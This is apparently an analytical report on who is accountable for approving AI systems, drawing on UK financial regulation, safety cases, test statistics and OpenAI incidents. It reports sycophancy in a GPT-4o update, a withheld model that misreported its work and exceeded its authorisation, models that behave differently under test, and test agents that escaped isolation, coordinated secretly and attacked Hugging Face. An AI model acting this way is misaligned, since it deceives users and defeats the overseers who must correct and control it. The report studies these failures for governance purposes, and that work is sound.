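- What went wrong in the pilot, and why should we expect the full release to go better?

The manager should also show the board the supplier's letter, caveats included, instead of a sentence vouching for it.

The comparison is limited because SABIS's suppliers could have finished their tests and confirmed that their equipment would carry the expected load, whereas a language model's supplier can never finish testing, since customers will always ask things that nobody tried. A manager who asks the supplier all the right questions will therefore still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. This makes it more important to distinguish what the supplier has observed from what it hopes is true, because the manager has so little else to go on.

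Many firms seem to be in Abarca's position. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey it published with the FCA on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators had changed the mix of firms and the questions. The detailed results cover only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so they don't describe the whole industry.

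Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. Legal 500 reports that, for highly material systems from outside, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contractual arrangements, though they may also have relied on other things. But the PRA told Abarca that good contracts were not enough and that a bank's actual oversight has to match them. Firms were also more likely to control risks from data before releasing a system than to keep monitoring and reviewing it afterwards.

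A manager's power to stop a system is worth less if the bank cannot operate without it, and many firms could not easily leave a supplier that let them down. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), three companies accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with model providers, and only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving their cloud provider.

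### Where the Mills Review expects the regime to strain

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its own senior officials, how AI might change consumer finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills received 140 written submissions. *The Mills Review* (July 2026) reports that no firm argued for changing how the regime holds senior managers accountable. Mills agrees that the regime still works, but expects it to become harder to apply as people hand more decisions to machines.

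Mills describes five roles that a person can have in relation to an AI system. The table illustrates each role with a bank's decisions about loans.

| Human role | Example | Mills's view of the Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A loan officer asks the AI to summarise an application | Works well |
| Collaborator | The officer and the AI assess the application together | Works well |
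| Consultant | The AI recommends a decision and the officer makes it | Works well, if the officer can really challenge the recommendation |
| Approver | The AI prepares the loan and the officer authorises it | Accountability is still clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | The AI grants loans within set limits and the officer monitors the results | Meaningful control is hard to demonstrate |

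The problem with observers is mainly evidence. A named manager is still legally responsible, but if the system makes thousands of decisions a day, changes over time and depends on other companies' models, that manager may have trouble showing what each step prevented. Mills expects that future models that are easier to understand and better tools for checking models before and after release will help. Meanwhile, Mills recommends that the FCA explain how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps, and that firms keep testing systems in use and install controls that detect when a system leaves its expected bounds.

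In the regulators' survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. If Mills is right, the regime should currently work for most of what banks do with AI.

This may be too reassuring, because Mills orders systems by how much they do on their own, not by how opaque they are. A loan officer who receives 200 recommendations a day from an opaque model, and cannot check its reasoning, is formally responsible for every decision but actually makes few of them. Sparrow's fighter pilot has the same difficulty. Mills recognises that overloaded or poorly informed reviewers are a weak safeguard, but the table would still put this bank at a stage where the regime works well. A manager who wants to know how much control reviewers have should find out how often they reject the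 model's recommendations, and whether they were right to.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor governance

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, based on its supervision of firms and on tests that firms had run with its help. The paper made no new rules. Its examples are useful mainly because they give managers, and anyone judging them, a better idea of what the FCA considers reasonable.

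According to the FCA, senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and seek information and expertise where they lack it. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* lists other good practice, including continuous monitoring, trained oversight staff, clear escalation routes and a stated limit on how much risk the firm will take. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that one firm had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before release.

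Some firms released AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise a problem or challenge a decision, and the governance these firms added later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, so they also lacked records of their decisions. Some changed their AI systems without changing how they monitored them.

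A manager at one of these firms would struggle to defend even a sensible decision about AI. The manager could not show who had considered the risk, and a developer who noticed a problem would have had nobody obvious to tell.

The FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The FCA made this concession when discussing what to tell customers, who need to know that a firm is using AI, what the AI's limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The concession does not excuse a senior manager from asking technical questions, but it suggests that opacity alone does not put a firm in breach.

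The FCA gives no figure for how much testing is enough or how often a manager should review a system. It says firms should apply its examples in proportion to their size. This leaves managers room for judgement, but a regulator could decide after a disaster that their judgement was poor.

### Who can refuse a launch at a frontier developer

No regulator approves the executives of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies have mostly written their own rules about who decides. A quick way to judge those rules is to check who can refuse a launch and who can overrule the refusal.

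OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework assigned an internal Safety Advisory Group to review evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The group could recommend against a launch but could not forbid one. The chief executive or a designee made the final decision and could accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee could demand information and review these decisions, and the board could reverse them. OpenAI had also announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

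Formally, the chief executive could overrule the safety experts, and the board could overrule the chief executive. The board can use this power only if directors hear about a disagreement before the launch. A committee that sees a recommendation after several rounds of editing may not know that anyone disagreed, just as TSB's directors did not see the caveats in SABIS's letter.

In August 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed severe risks from its models. A company can move this work to other teams and sometimes do it better, because people who build a product may take safety more seriously when they cannot leave it to another department. But spreading the work makes it easier for everyone to assume that somebody else is doing it. A British bank that reassigned duties this way would have to update its statements of responsibilities and its management responsibilities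 map. Any board in OpenAI's position should ask for a similar record that names the person now responsible for each of the old team's duties. It should also ask for confirmation that those people can still take their findings to someone other than the executive who wants to launch.

Anthropic has a named individual, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. In October 2024 it appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under the policy published that month, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose directors, before going ahead. This seems to have given the officer a veto, which OpenAI's advisory group did not have. But the policy did not say what would happen if the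 two disagreed, and Kaplan, as a co-founder with an interest in the company's success, is not an outsider. Both companies revise these documents often, so anyone judging a particular release should use the version in force that day.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to the British approach. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define who oversees the most serious risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is done properly. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This guards against giving managers a title without the means to do the job, which is a common failing. But signing is voluntary, and companies still choose which individual can stop a release.

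### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic also have duties under Delaware law, because both companies are incorporated there. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems, and must not consciously ignore the warnings it produces.

In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers owe this duty too. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. The judge reasoned that officers are often better placed than directors to notice trouble, and that they must report it upwards. An officer's duty normally covers only their own area, though they may also have to report a sufficiently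 glaring problem they come across elsewhere. The head of safety at an AI company would therefore have a duty to tell the board about a serious warning, at least where it pointed to a breach of the law.

This duty is much weaker than the British one. Shareholders must show bad faith, which usually means that an officer made no real attempt to monitor a risk or knowingly disregarded a warning. Abarca would probably not have been liable in Delaware, because he did ask for assurance, although he relied on it too much. The courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty to business risks that involve no breach of the law. Any damages go to the company, not to the people its product has harmed. Even the McDonald's case ended without a judgment against Fairhurst. The court dismissed the claims against the directors a few weeks later, and it dismissed the claim against him too because the board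 could then decide whether to sue him.

### One name or several

A company outside British finance has to make several of these choices for itself, starting with how many people to name. A single name makes it clear whom to ask but can create a moral crumple zone, while a committee brings back the problem of many hands. At TSB, the heads of the business units all signed the same statement that they were ready to migrate, except that Abarca's had the extra paragraph about SABIS. It is hard to believe that so many executives independently examined their departments and reached the same conclusion in the same words.

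It is probably best for one senior manager to decide whether to approve the launch, while others answer in writing for defined parts of the decision, such as the accuracy of the test results or the staffing of the team that monitors the system. The company should also record who may overrule a refusal. Anyone who overrules one should have to give written reasons and become accountable for the launch. Otherwise, a chief executive could privately overrule a safety officer and still launch the system under the officer's name.

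A company must also decide whether to create a new role. An existing head of lending or claims has a budget and staff, and can redesign the service if the model does not work. A new chief AI officer may understand models better but be unable to stop another executive's product. At most companies that use AI in an ordinary business, the executive in charge of that business should therefore answer for the AI, with an expert who can advise against a release and take the disagreement to the board. The case for a separate officer with a veto is much stronger at a frontier developer, where the model is the business and the executive who runs it is under the most pressure to launch.

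A legal system can hold both the individual and the company liable, as Britain's does. TSB's fine from the PRA was more than 200 times as large as Abarca's, and only a company could pay compensation on the scale that such failures require. But a company can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Mills thinks personal accountability could restrain firms in a technological race from putting growth above everything else, because they cannot budget for a sanction on an individual as easily.

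### Does personal liability do more harm than good?

Managers who fear punishment may spend their time collecting documents to protect themselves instead of making the system safer. The TSB case supports this worry. The bank had an elaborate grid of assurance questions, an online store of evidence, three layers of risk control and outside consultants who wrote over 40 reports. The resulting memorandum ran to almost a thousand pages but left out the letter the directors most needed to see.

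Britain's experience with the regime as a whole partly supports this. In July 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's burden on firms, which suggests that ministers thought much of the paperwork unnecessary. Participants in the Bank of England's meetings said that risk departments' caution could delay AI projects, partly because staff wanted to be able to show full compliance. They disagreed about whether this caution was excessive.

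There is some evidence on the other side, though it is not very strong. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms may want to please their regulator, and the survey recorded their opinions rather than measuring behaviour. Still, firms that thought the regime was only paperwork could have said so. The Abarca case also gives managers a reason to avoid empty documents, because the PRA gave Abarca no credit for having a letter on file and based its case partly on his failure to question its contents.

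The claim that liability drives good people away is harder to test, because nobody records who decided not to apply. Candidates may well fear liability more than the risk warrants. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal fees with their own money. Directors worried about it anyway. The risk to British senior managers also looks modest, judging by the few fines so far, and Abarca's fine was about a tenth of a year's income after the discount. But an investigation can last for years and end a manager's career even if the manager wins, so counting fines understates the risk to a candidate.

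AI could make this problem worse. A capable candidate might accept responsibility for a bank's payments system, which engineers can repair, but refuse to answer for a model that nobody can explain. Clearer guidance on reasonable steps might reassure such a candidate. Feedback to Mills suggested that such guidance could increase confidence in using more autonomous AI, though that feedback was about adoption rather than recruitment. Giving the manager real power to refuse would also help, because the best candidates would probably turn down the job without it.

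Companies can also limit defensive paperwork by choosing carefully what they ask managers to sign. Asking a manager to declare a system "ready" encourages them to collect reassurance. It would be better to ask which results worried the manager most, who disagreed with the release and what would make the manager stop it. These questions are harder to answer with a standard paragraph, and a manager who has not spoken to the developers will probably struggle to answer them at all.

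## Approving a system that cannot be fully explained

Even a manager who can answer such questions has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Doctors have had this problem with general anaesthetics, which they have used since the 1840s although researchers still disagree about how the drugs work. An anaesthetist knows what dose is safe, which patients should not have the drug and which signs of trouble to look for, and watches the patient throughout the operation. The manager of an opaque AI system has to gather similar knowledge with far less experience to draw on.

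### Evidence that can stand in for an explanation

In a hypothetical case, a gas supplier wants a language model to answer customers' messages. Most messages concern bills, but about 200 a day come from people who may have a gas leak or a boiler giving off carbon monoxide, and a wrong answer to one of these messages could kill a family. Marta, the senior manager, cannot find out how the model decides what a message is about.

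She can ask for behavioural tests, in which developers send the model thousands of messages and count the wrong answers. She can also limit what the model does, so that she relies less on the tests. For example, ordinary software, which an engineer can explain line by line, could search each message for words such as "gas" and "smell" and send a fixed emergency reply without using the model.

Monitoring after release catches some failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that was given to some of the company's staff and failed in ways the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action instead of single steps, and then restored limited access. Marta could do something similar by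 having staff read every reply before it goes to the customer for the first few weeks. Once replies go straight to customers, monitoring finds a mistake only after someone has received it, when the supplier can still correct a wrong bill but may be too late to help a family with a gas leak.

Interpretability research is most useful to Marta for narrow questions. It cannot show that the model is safe, but it might show whether the model recognises her test messages as tests, as Anthropic's translation tool did with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI plans to use interpretability more broadly. Researchers from Goodfire will analyse its models' internals to monitor and debug training, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

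Marta now has test results, a word filter, a monitoring plan and perhaps a specialist's opinion. She still needs a reason to think that together they mean the service is safe.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Companies now write safety cases for aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Marta's might look like this in outline:

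| Part | What it does | Marta's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something precise enough to be false | When a message suggests a gas leak or carbon monoxide, the customer gets emergency instructions at least 999 times in 1,000 |
| Argument | Gives the reasons for believing the claim | The filter catches the obvious messages, and the model recognises nearly all the others |
| Evidence | Supplies the facts behind the argument | No wrong answers to 3,000 test messages adapted from old emergency calls; records of a six-week pilot |
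| Assumptions | Lists what has to be true for the evidence to count | Customers write much as callers used to speak; customers get the version that the developers tested |
| Defeaters | Lists what would make the argument fail | A customer with carbon monoxide poisoning mentions only a headache; the supplier of the model updates it; the model behaves differently in tests |

People who are new to safety cases tend to leave out the argument, because good test results seem to need no interpretation. Feakins and colleagues found this omission in a published example of an AI safety case, which gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack but no argument connecting the two. Readers had to guess why the tests would have exposed such a risk.

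Defeaters are probably the most useful part for a manager. Even if all of Marta's evidence is accurate, the system could still give a customer with a headache advice about painkillers. She can respond by testing the system with messages about symptoms, or by sending anyone who mentions feeling ill to a human.

OpenAI provides a real example. Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors, is examining claims there about "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. According to thezvi, the claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on each other. If a model could plan subversion without detectable reasoning, the lack of observed attempts would be weak evidence that there had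 been none.

Some risk always remains, and a safety case should name the person who accepts it. British practice is to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues cite as an example joint work by OpenAI and Apollo that cut how often a model schemed, or secretly pursued its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Someone at the developer has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more work to reduce it.

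### Objections to safety cases

Companies can write safety cases to justify a decision they have already made, which engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official review found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for over 30 years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm how people think, and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development.

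They also criticize how AI companies use safety cases, most of which argue that a model is safe to release because tests just before release found nothing badly wrong. Aircraft engines are also tested, but people trust them mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because engineers can calculate what a thicker blade will do, while nobody can calculate what new training data will do to a language model. But a manager can still ask what the developers changed in training and why.

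AI has also made it easier to write a safety case that nobody understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but a model can now generate a coherent one in minutes. They want decision-makers to show their understanding by defending the case without AI assistance, predicting how it would change if some of the evidence were weaker, and spotting the flaw in a plausible but bad argument.

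They do not expect a manager to master everything. Marta may rely on a statistician's judgement if she understands what part it plays in the argument and can say why she trusts the statistician. She should also list what she does not understand and ask whether her decision depends on each item. She can leave the items it doesn't depend on. For the others, she has to learn more, find someone she has good reason to trust, or not approve the system.

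Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI risk. They have not yet checked whether the proposed tests measure a manager's understanding. They also note that frontier developers do not give customers safety cases for their models. A company like Marta's therefore has to make its safety argument without the part that only the developer could write.

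### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of emergency messages, and the test messages are independent and resemble the ones customers will send. The chance that *n* tests produce no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a failure rate as implausible if it would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

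For 3,000 clean tests, 3 ÷ 3,000 gives an upper bound of 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000. Marta's claim only just passes. The same calculation for a service with a million uses a day looks like this:

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

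These are upper bounds, so the real number of failures could be much lower. But a manager cannot tell from 3,000 clean tests whether to expect none or a thousand. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

Marta gets 200 emergency messages a day, and her bound allows one failure every five days. She would not accept this, so she needs the filter. If it catches 95% of emergencies before the model sees them, and the ones it misses are no harder for the model than the ones it catches, the bound becomes one failure every 100 days. The missed messages are probably harder, though, because a customer who mentions only a headache gets past the filter and is also the most likely to mislead the model.

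To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, she would need about three million tests without a failure. If a person took a minute to check each reply, the checking would require 50,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work. Another AI model could check the replies much faster, but if it missed half of the failures, she would need twice as many tests.

The arithmetic assumes good tests, and they can fall short in several ways:

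- **The tests are near-copies.** If staff wrote 30 messages and software paraphrased each of them 100 times, Marta may have little more evidence than 30 tests would give her. The bound for 30 tests is about 10%.
- **The tests leave something out.** Suppose 2% of real emergency messages mention only symptoms, and the model gets 30% of those wrong. That alone makes the failure rate 0.6%, six times her bound, and no number of tests about the smell of gas would reveal it.
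- **The developers have already used the tests.** If they find six failures, retrain the model on those messages and run the same tests again, a clean result shows mainly that the model has learned the answers.
- **The model behaves differently when tested.** The calculation then describes its behaviour in tests only.

Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much this last problem could matter. The model did not misbehave in any of 100 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 3% on its misbehaviour rate. But the rate rose well above that in some settings once researchers suppressed the model's apparent suspicion of being tested. Nobody knows whether the altered model is a better guide to real use, but more scenarios of the same kind would not have settled the question.

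According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level above which they will not proceed. A manager can enforce such a rule without knowing how the model recognises tests.

### The GPT-4o update

Experienced developers sometimes notice problems that no test measures, and a manager then has to decide how much weight to give an unexplained impression. OpenAI faced this decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

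The update did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, a practice it informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not identify the problem as sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its researchers were working on related problems.

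OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's vague unease. It relied on the numbers and began the release on Thursday 24 April. The new model flattered people and also encouraged their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

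OpenAI's later, tentative explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new training reward for answers to which users gave a thumbs-up. Nobody had this explanation before the launch, but everyone involved could have known about the new reward. This supports Feakins and colleagues' view that a safety case should cover training. A safety case author who had to list the changes and what might go wrong with each could reasonably have asked why users might give a thumbs-up to an answer that wasn't good.

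The trial with users was also weaker evidence than it looked. It measured whether people liked the model, and people often enjoy flattery, so the problem the testers had half noticed would tend to improve the score. The result therefore gave little reason to dismiss their unease.

OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" and changed its procedure. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials looked good.

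### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at completing demanding tasks without help, and it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. But it did worse on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

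*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* (Reporter.gr) reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persist when it meets obstacles. The reports attribute the decision to shelve the model to the company and name nobody who made it, whereas a British bank could hardly give its regulator an explanation that named no decision-maker.

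OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented the decision as a normal part of business.

### How much to trust a developer's judgement

In 2026 OpenAI treated dishonesty and overstepping as sufficient reasons to withhold a model, as it had promised the year before, without waiting for anyone to explain what in the network caused them. This partly supports the view that the company ignored its staff in the first episode, learned from it and listened in the second.

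But the second decision was easier, because measurements supported the researchers who worried about GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas they had contradicted the feeling of GPT-4o's testers. OpenAI was also in a position to wait, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and had other models on the way. The real test of its promise would be a profitable model with excellent scores that a few experienced people dislike for reasons they cannot put into words. If OpenAI has faced such a case since 2025, it has not published an account of it.

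Two cases are also too few to estimate how often uneasy developers are right, and companies seldom write about launches where someone had doubts and nothing went wrong. If testers feel that something is wrong with half of all models, a manager who blocks a launch whenever they have doubts will release very little and will soon start to ignore the testers.

Barrett and colleagues propose a sensible approach to this situation, although they intended it for the decision-maker's own doubts. They treat unease as a reason to search for a specific problem. If the unease remains after the search, it is added to the safety case as a defeater that someone has to answer. If it disappears, the reason is recorded. OpenAI could have asked its testers for the conversations that bothered them most and looked for what these had in common. It could then have written a hundred messages in which users describe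 bad plans, and counted how often the new model approved compared with the old one. This would probably have taken days, and the change to the chatbot's personality was not urgent.

How long to search should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in a day, but it could not undo what people had done on the model's advice in the meantime. Marta should be willing to wait longer, because one bad answer about carbon monoxide could be fatal. A manager in either case should not demand a mechanism before starting to look, because with an opaque system that would mean ignoring nearly every early warning, including the correct ones.

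### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

A manager who approves a system in stages can learn from each stage before taking a larger risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes such a procedure. It divides a model's life into research, deployment to staff and deployment to customers, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment during research. It published early guidelines for this stage in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, the same day it announced its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. It now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. According to thezvi, the steps in the guidelines include approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.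 The guidelines also allow for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are not yet as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Internal deployment exposes the model to more of the world. Staff can connect it to the internet and the company's chat system and code, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on monitoring. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. External deployment adds millions of strangers, some of whom will try to misuse the model. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before this stage. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee also have roles in the procedure.

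Staged approval suits opaque systems because it produces evidence that no laboratory test could. With the long-running model that OpenAI paused in July, for example, a few employees discovered the failures before any customer could. Staged approval also slows releases, which OpenAI accepts.

It has some weaknesses that a manager should watch for. Employees are poor stand-ins for the public. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o episode that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and software engineers testing a model at work may seldom ask for such advice. Refusing approval also gets harder at each stage, because by the final review hundreds of colleagues may depend on the model and marketing staff may have a launch date. Internal use can also be dangerous. Jain said that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" when it ships models to users, according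 to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. This suggests that the bar is lower for internal use, even though a model inside the company may have access to much more valuable systems.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how much the reviews influence decisions. Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

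### What to write in the approval record

An approval decision should leave a record that someone could use to judge it a year later, without the benefit of hindsight. The manager should write it before the release and not change it afterwards, except to add dated notes. It doesn't need to be long, and it can refer to the safety case for detail. It should contain:

1. The exact version of the system, what it may be used for, and what it may not do.
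2. The name of the person who approved it, and of anyone who could have overruled a refusal.
3. The main claim of the safety case, with the evidence that most supports it and the evidence that most counts against it.
4. The number of tests, how the developers chose them, and how many failures a day the results still allow at the expected level of use.
5. What the developers changed since the last version, including how they trained it.
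6. What the manager does not understand but is relying on, and whose judgement the manager is trusting instead.
7. Unresolved defeaters, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.
8. What the company will monitor, who can stop the system, and which results would make them do so.
9. Every objection to the release, who raised it, and why the manager accepted or overruled it.

Companies are likely to find the last item the hardest. "Concerns were noted and on balance we decided to proceed" is almost worthless because it would fit any objection to any system. Barrett and colleagues suggest checking whether a safety case is coherent only because somebody has smoothed over experts' disagreement. A board should be suspicious if the record shows no objections to a complicated new system.

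Suppose Owen, one of Marta's developers, thinks the model is too quick to reassure anxious customers. He cannot say why he thinks so, and the model has passed every test. A useful entry would record his objection in his own words and what Marta did about it. Her team wrote 150 new messages as if from anxious customers, and two reviewers who did not know about Owen's objection read the model's replies. They found four that were too reassuring, all about bills. Marta is overruling Owen because none of the four concerned an emergency and staff will read all replies to anxious customers for the first month. She will withdraw the model if staff find a reply that plays down a possible leak.

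Owen should see this entry before Marta signs it and have the chance to correct it. If he still thinks she is wrong, the entry should include his disagreement. If a customer is later hurt, the board can see what he warned of, what she did to check it and what she thought would make the risk acceptable. If his objection turns out to be wrong, the entry will help the next manager judge how much weight to give an impression like his.

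## Getting warnings to someone who can act

Owen could take his objection straight to Marta, who had the authority to refuse the release. A developer at a large AI company may not know who has that authority, and several teams may each hold part of the evidence. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. OpenAI has since published enough to show where the warnings stopped, but often not enough to explain why.

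### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

Most of the public evidence comes from two documents of 26 August, OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | What OpenAI has not made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for each other, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Not disclosed | Whom the team told, if anyone |
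| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | Who gave this advice, why, and whether they knew what the other team had seen in May |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found; tests resumed on 7 July | Who approved the restart |
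| 8–13 July | Nothing about the attack, by OpenAI's account, although agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July | No response | Whether anyone was watching these tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data | Whether anyone yet suspected OpenAI's own models |
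| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Who could have stopped them sooner |
| 20–21 July | Stolen credentials that OpenAI found matched ones that Hugging Face had already cancelled | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public | When the board first heard |

On 5 July, according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed. Responders had traced an alert to it eight days earlier, and another team at the company had watched an agent use it in May.

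Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the agents' messages. It was a quick and probably competent software repair. But leaders who knew about the messages would have had reason to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, and whether they would start again. The agents resumed cooperating the day after the tests restarted.

OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It found out almost by accident. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true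 of what the agents did on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect that activity to the break-in.

The slow response on 19 July also allowed agents to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

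OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while in its post from the same day it writes "should have". METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, also published an independent investigation that day. But Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the weeks in which staff received the warnings.

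### Three ways a warning can fail

A board investigating this incident would want to know whether nobody raised a concern, somebody raised one but nobody with authority heard it, or somebody heard it but had no power to stop the work. Any of these failures could produce the same timeline.

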